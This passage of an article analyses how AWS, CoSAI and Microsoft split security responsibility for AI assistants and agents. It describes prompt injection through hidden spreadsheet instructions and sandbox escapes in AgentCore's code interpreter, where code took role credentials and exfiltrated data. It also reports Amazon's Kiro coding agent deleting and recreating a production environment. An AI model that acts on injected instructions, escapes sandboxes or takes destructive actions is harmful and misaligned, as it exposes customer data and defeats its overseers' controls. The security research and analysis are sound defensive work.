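*Secure a generative AI assistant with OWASP Top 10 mitigation*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, recommends the matrix for understanding the "specific mix of the shared responsibility" that applies to an application. But in May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wrote in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* that AWS had no published shared responsibility model for AI. The document's reviewers included an Amazon employee.

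Both positions are understandable. The matrix tells a customer what it controls and what to consider, but it doesn't name the accountable party for each part of the system, as CoSAI tries to do. CoSAI's example is a prompt injection attack that exposes personal data through a chatbot:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses.
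- The cloud platform is accountable for protections such as keeping customers' processes apart.
- The application's developer is accountable for input checks and data access.
- The organization that deploys the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and preparing for incidents.

The support company is both developer and deployer, so it would still do most of the work. But CoSAI also gives Anthropic a share of the work that the Bedrock user guide doesn't mention. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to law and contracts.

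Those contracts can differ between systems in the same scope. Three companies could each build a Scope 3 chatbot on Bedrock, one with Amazon's Nova, one with Anthropic's Claude and one with Alibaba's Qwen. All three would control the same parts of their systems, but they would have different protection if someone claimed that a chatbot's answer infringed a copyright.

AWS's service terms promise to defend customers of its Nova models against infringement claims and pay any judgment or settlement, subject to several exclusions. One exclusion applies when the infringement wouldn't have happened without the customer's fine-tuning, so a company that moves from Scope 3 to Scope 4 can lose some of its protection. AWS's list of covered services doesn't include Claude or Qwen.

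According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude on Amazon Bedrock under its own terms and promises to defend customers against claims. That promise excludes claims that arise from the customer's data or from combining Claude's output with other companies' technology, as a chatbot with retrieval may well do. AWS sells the Qwen models, but customers must also accept each model's license.

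These promises cover only intellectual property, not leaks of personal data. Under its standard customer agreement, AWS must use "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help secure customers' content, and customers are responsible for configuring its services properly. AWS gives no warranty for other companies' models and generally limits its liability to what the customer paid for the relevant services over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's terms contain a similar limit. The customer must also cover AWS's losses from other people's claims about the customer's use of the services.

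If the chatbot reveals Y's address and Y sues, the company will probably bear most of the cost under these terms, even if a weakness in Claude contributed. Large customers may negotiate better terms, and some laws override such limits.

A model provider can also change how much control customers have over their data without moving them to another scope. To use Claude Fable 5 when it arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's responses to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and allow human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic set this requirement on every platform that offered the model. One commenter with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the privacy agreement that US law requires, because their organization had one only with AWS.

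Three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke everyone's access to it, citing a US government export control directive. AWS now offers the model again. Under its current rules, AWS staff act as reviewers, and AWS consults the model provider before exempting a customer from data retention. A chatbot built on Fable 5 would have been in Scope 3 throughout these changes.

### Microsoft's alternative

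Microsoft divides responsibility for AI across three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. The customer's share of each layer depends on whether the customer rents infrastructure, builds on a managed platform or uses finished software. Microsoft recommends starting with finished software, such as its own Copilot products, which leaves the customer with the least to secure and also benefits Microsoft's business.

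AWS puts both a company that uses Claude through Bedrock and a company that runs somebody else's model on its own rented servers in Scope 3. But Saner's colleagues acknowledge that the second company has to check that the model's files come from a trusted source and scan them for vulnerabilities. Microsoft would put the first company under managed platforms and the second under infrastructure, where it makes customers responsible for the security of their models.

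AWS's scopes give more detail about contracts and training than Microsoft's categories do. Microsoft puts all finished software in one category, whether or not the employer has an agreement with the provider, and has no separate category for fine-tuning.

Microsoft treats filtering attacks as partly the platform's job and says its managed services have built-in safety systems, while AWS supplies Guardrails for customers to configure. Microsoft still expects the application to have its own safety system, so a customer that builds a chatbot has safety work to do on either cloud. Microsoft's three layers also don't separate the company that trained the model from the company that runs it.

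## AI agents and disputes over who is at fault

An agent's mistakes can do damage before anyone notices, because it can act without waiting for a person to read its answer.

Betz talked about this in May 2025, shortly before he left AWS, on a podcast from the UK technology magazine Computing. He described five lessons from AWS's own work with AI, which include the following, according to Computing's *Why AWS doesn’t let AI run the show (yet)*:

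- Treat AI output like any other untrusted input.
- Keep access credentials separate from prompts.
- Test generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before using it in production.

Software checks untrusted input before acting on it. If the support chatbot submits a request for a $5,000 refund, the refund program should compare that amount with the price of the order before it pays. Keeping credentials out of prompts helps because nobody can extract a password from a model that never received it. A sandbox limits what bad code can reach during testing.

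Betz also asked for audit trails, so that users and security teams can find out how an agent reached a decision. He recommended red-teaming, in which a company's own testers attack its systems, and he wanted people to stay involved in decisions. All of this work falls to whoever builds or runs the agent, which on AWS is usually the customer.

### Measuring autonomy

After Betz left, AWS published a second matrix, the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, for agents. Its four scopes depend on how much the agent can do without a person, whereas the five scopes in the earlier matrix depend on how much of the system the customer controls. AWS illustrates the four scopes with an assistant that schedules meetings.

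| Scope | Who starts the work | What the agent may change | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | A person | Nothing | Finds times when everyone is free but can't book a meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | A person | Only what a person approves | Suggests a time and waits for approval before sending invitations |
| 3. Supervised agency | A person | Anything within set limits, without further approval | Chooses a time and sends the invitations |
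| 4. Full agency | The agent, in response to events | Anything within the limits of its design, with little oversight | Reads in the meeting notes that people agreed to meet next week, and invites them |

A system's category can change in one matrix but not the other. The support chatbot built on Claude counts as a pre-trained model in the earlier matrix whether it only looks up orders or pays refunds on its own, and the company controls the same parts of the system either way. But in the agentic matrix, paying refunds moves the chatbot from no agency to supervised agency, and a successful prompt injection can then cost the company money.

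More autonomy also creates security work that a simple chatbot doesn't require. An agent that remembers earlier conversations can store false information from an attacker and act on it weeks later. An agent with full agency may also start work when nobody has signed in, so the sign-in check that protected shoppers in the order-history service won't work. The agent then needs its own identity and permissions, and the company has to decide how far those permissions extend.

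Like the earlier matrix, this one doesn't assign each task to AWS or the customer. AWS does that in its documentation for AgentCore, the part of Bedrock that runs agents. *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes AWS responsible for the infrastructure, patching the operating system and isolating each session in its own small virtual machine. The customer is responsible for the agent's code, its permissions, the commands it runs and preventing prompt injection.

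The customer must also keep track of which session belongs to which user, because AgentCore doesn't enforce this. If the company's software mixes up two session numbers, one shopper could continue another's conversation, even though AWS has isolated the two sessions. AWS takes responsibility for isolating each virtual machine and makes the customer responsible for everything running inside it.

### Rules outside the model

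In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the industry how to secure agents. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, by Ryland and two colleagues, summarizes AWS's response. Two of the principles extend existing practice. Developers should apply secure development methods to the whole system, including the model, and test it again whenever the model, prompts or tools change. They should also keep traditional controls such as least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its task needs. AWS considers these controls at least as important for agents because agents act faster and on a larger scale than people.

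The central principle is that fixed controls outside the model should enforce the rules. Prompt injection can override a developer's instructions to the model, but ordinary software between the agent and its tools applies the same rule every time. If the support company limits automatic refunds to $50, the software will reject a $500 refund even if an attacker gets the model to approve it.

Fixed rules protect only against what somebody can define in advance. A fraudulent $40 refund would fall under the limit, and lowering the limit would hold up honest customers. AWS expects that specialized agents might eventually replace some fixed rules and make better decisions in context, though it says this option can only emerge from experience and evaluation. That expectation is hard to reconcile with AWS's own argument, since those agents would presumably also rely on models that an attacker could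 manipulate.

The remaining principle is that an agent should earn its autonomy. At first, a person decides on every high-consequence action, such as a payment or a change to important production data. The company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the results stay good, the company can move to checking that type of action after the fact, and later let the agent handle it with full autonomy. The company should be ready to bring back human approval if the results get worse, and some limits should stay in place however well the agent performs.

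AWS warns against asking people to approve everything, because reviewers who face too many requests start to approve them by reflex. AWS describes this as "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail". For example, an employee who clicks "approve" on hundreds of refunds a day would be formally responsible for each one without having examined it.

Reflexive approval also makes the evidence for giving the agent more autonomy unreliable. If reviewers accept whatever the agent recommends, the records will show near-perfect agreement, and the agent will seem ready for more autonomy. The company has to check outcomes, for instance by sampling refunds to see whether the customers were owed the money.

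### Greenlight

AWS began offering a version of these outside controls in December 2025. Its Policy feature checks each of an agent's tool calls, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). Teams write rules in ordinary language, and the software converts them into Cedar rules like those in the credit card example.

On December 1, 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to check what an agent's rules allow. It is available in preview. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users feel human approval defeats the purpose of automation, and AWS wants Greenlight to replace much of that approval.

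*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued for it with a calculation. Garman said that an agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each step has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. The exact figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. In practice an agent can often notice a failed step and repeat it, so the result is closer to a worst case, but it shows why a low per-step error rate isn't enough for long tasks involving money.

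Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, described how a company uses the service:

1. Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations by default, and the team chooses which connections to allow.
2. The team selects material such as business procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
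3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access.
4. The team sees which recorded calls the proposed rules would have blocked, and approves or rejects them.
5. Software outside the agent checks every tool call against the approved rules.

Automated reasoning is most useful in step 3. A company might forbid its chatbot from reading the payments database but let it use a reporting tool that reads the same database. Ordinary tests would find this only if somebody tried that combination, but a logical proof covers every combination the rules permit.

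The proof shows that the rules work as written, but not that the company chose the right ones. AWS vice president Shawn Bice gave the example of an airline with 100,000 rebookings a day, where errors in 1% of them could leave 1,000 people without a flight. *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) reports that Greenlight suggested a rule against stranding anyone and then proved that the rule holds. A check on tool calls can stop an agent from canceling a ticket before booking another, but it can't find a seat when every flight is full.

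Customers are still responsible for approving the rules, even if a model wrote them. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Garman told AWS's partner companies that customers "need your help" to put such tools in place. Garman was promoting a business opportunity to consultants, but also acknowledging that many customers can't do this work alone.

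### The AgentCore code interpreter

Two security companies had already tested where AWS's responsibility for agents ends. Both examined AgentCore's code interpreter, which runs programs for an agent, for example to add up the figures in a spreadsheet. The customer gives the interpreter a role that determines which AWS resources it can use. If someone hides instructions in the spreadsheet, the agent may write harmful code and run it with that role's permissions.

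Customers could limit the danger by choosing "sandbox" mode, which AWS's documentation described as providing "complete isolation with no external network access". Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* showed that code in the sandbox could obtain the role's temporary credentials. An attacker could then use them outside the sandbox, including for actions that its network restrictions would have prevented.

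AWS replied that this was expected behavior. It said customers must configure the role properly under the shared responsibility model and not give the interpreter excessive permissions. It also published a guidance page explaining the risk.

BeyondTrust (2026) challenged the promise of isolation. Its researchers showed that an attacker who got code to run in the sandbox could send it commands and take data out through a route AWS had left open. This exposed any data the role could read, which might include customer records and passwords.

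BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS released a fix in November but withdrew it the same month because of unspecified "other factors". In December, it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead, and gave the weakness a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the route in April.

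AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that sandbox mode needed the open route to work with S3, and that customers who wanted complete isolation could use a private network they configure themselves. AWS now describes sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access".

AWS has a good argument about the credentials. A program that uses a role needs some way to prove it may do so, and only the customer knows which files the program requires. If the interpreter can read only one harmless spreadsheet, an attacker who steals its credentials gains little. Customers could have prevented most of the damage by following least privilege, even if they didn't know how code could obtain the credentials.

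However, AWS had made that mistake easy. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 storage container in the customer's account and every password and key in its secrets service. After a disclosure by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, AWS added a warning that default roles were for development and testing. Customers who had used the toolkit before then had accepted permissions that AWS wrote.

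AWS's position is weaker on isolation, because keeping the sandbox closed appeared to be part of security of the cloud, which is AWS's job. A customer who read the original documentation had no reason to expect that data could leave the sandbox, but AWS had known since September 2025 that it could. The customer could still have limited the role or chosen the private network, but only by planning for the failure of a protection that AWS called complete.

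AWS rewrote the documentation but did not change the software, which made the open route the customer's problem. Customers who had already set up the product could learn of the risk from the new wording only if they reread the page. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo advised customers to move critical data out of sandbox mode immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. The April fix helped customers more than the new wording did because it also protected those who never read the page.

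Both security companies sell products that address such risks, and both relied on their own demonstrations. Neither reported an attack on a real customer.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In the other dispute, Amazon itself was using the agent. On February 19, 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS service had failed for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. TechTarget quoted an anonymous source in the article as saying that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and AWS never published its internal report, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted.

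A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that at least two such outages had occurred and that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem "without intervention". OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes the employee as calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a reply the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to Amazon, the failure affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It also said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

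According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Gizmodo objected that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did.

AWS's own advice to NIST also counts against the idea of a coincidence. It warned that people pause when something seems unusual, but that "agents might not inherently recognize ambiguities that are evident to humans". An engineer with too many permissions might still hesitate before deleting a working environment, so excess permissions matter more when an agent has them.

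Yet the same advice supports Amazon's main point. If a company shouldn't rely on a model to avoid harmful actions, it has to set permissions that limit the harm a bad decision can do. Whoever gave Kiro access to delete the environment failed to do that. Both accounts can therefore be true. Kiro made a poor choice, and people at Amazon had given it the access to carry it out.

It is less clear whether the engineer could have prevented the outage. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reported an AWS spokesperson's statement that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default and that users configure what it may do. The engineers may have turned these requests off, or somebody may have approved the deletion without understanding it. AWS warns that an agent on a user's laptop inherits all of that user's permissions. If the engineer's permissions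 were broader than expected, even a careful reviewer could have misjudged what Kiro could delete.

Amazon as an organization was in a better position to prevent the outage. Beforehand, it could have required a second person to review production changes, as it did afterward, or barred coding agents from deleting environments.

Cost Explorer's customers could not have known of the risk or prevented it. They had no say in who could change the service or which tools AWS's engineers used. Under the shared responsibility model, AWS was responsible for running the service, so it made no difference to customers whether Amazon blamed the engineer or the AI. But AWS also says that users configure Kiro's actions, so by its reasoning, an outside company that gave Kiro too much access and lost its own database would be at fault.

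A similar argument broke out in March 2026 over failures of Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that somebody deleted the reference before the staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI hadn't caused it. This time, though, Amazon also faulted its own systems, which it said had let an engineering team's error have a "broader impact than it should have".
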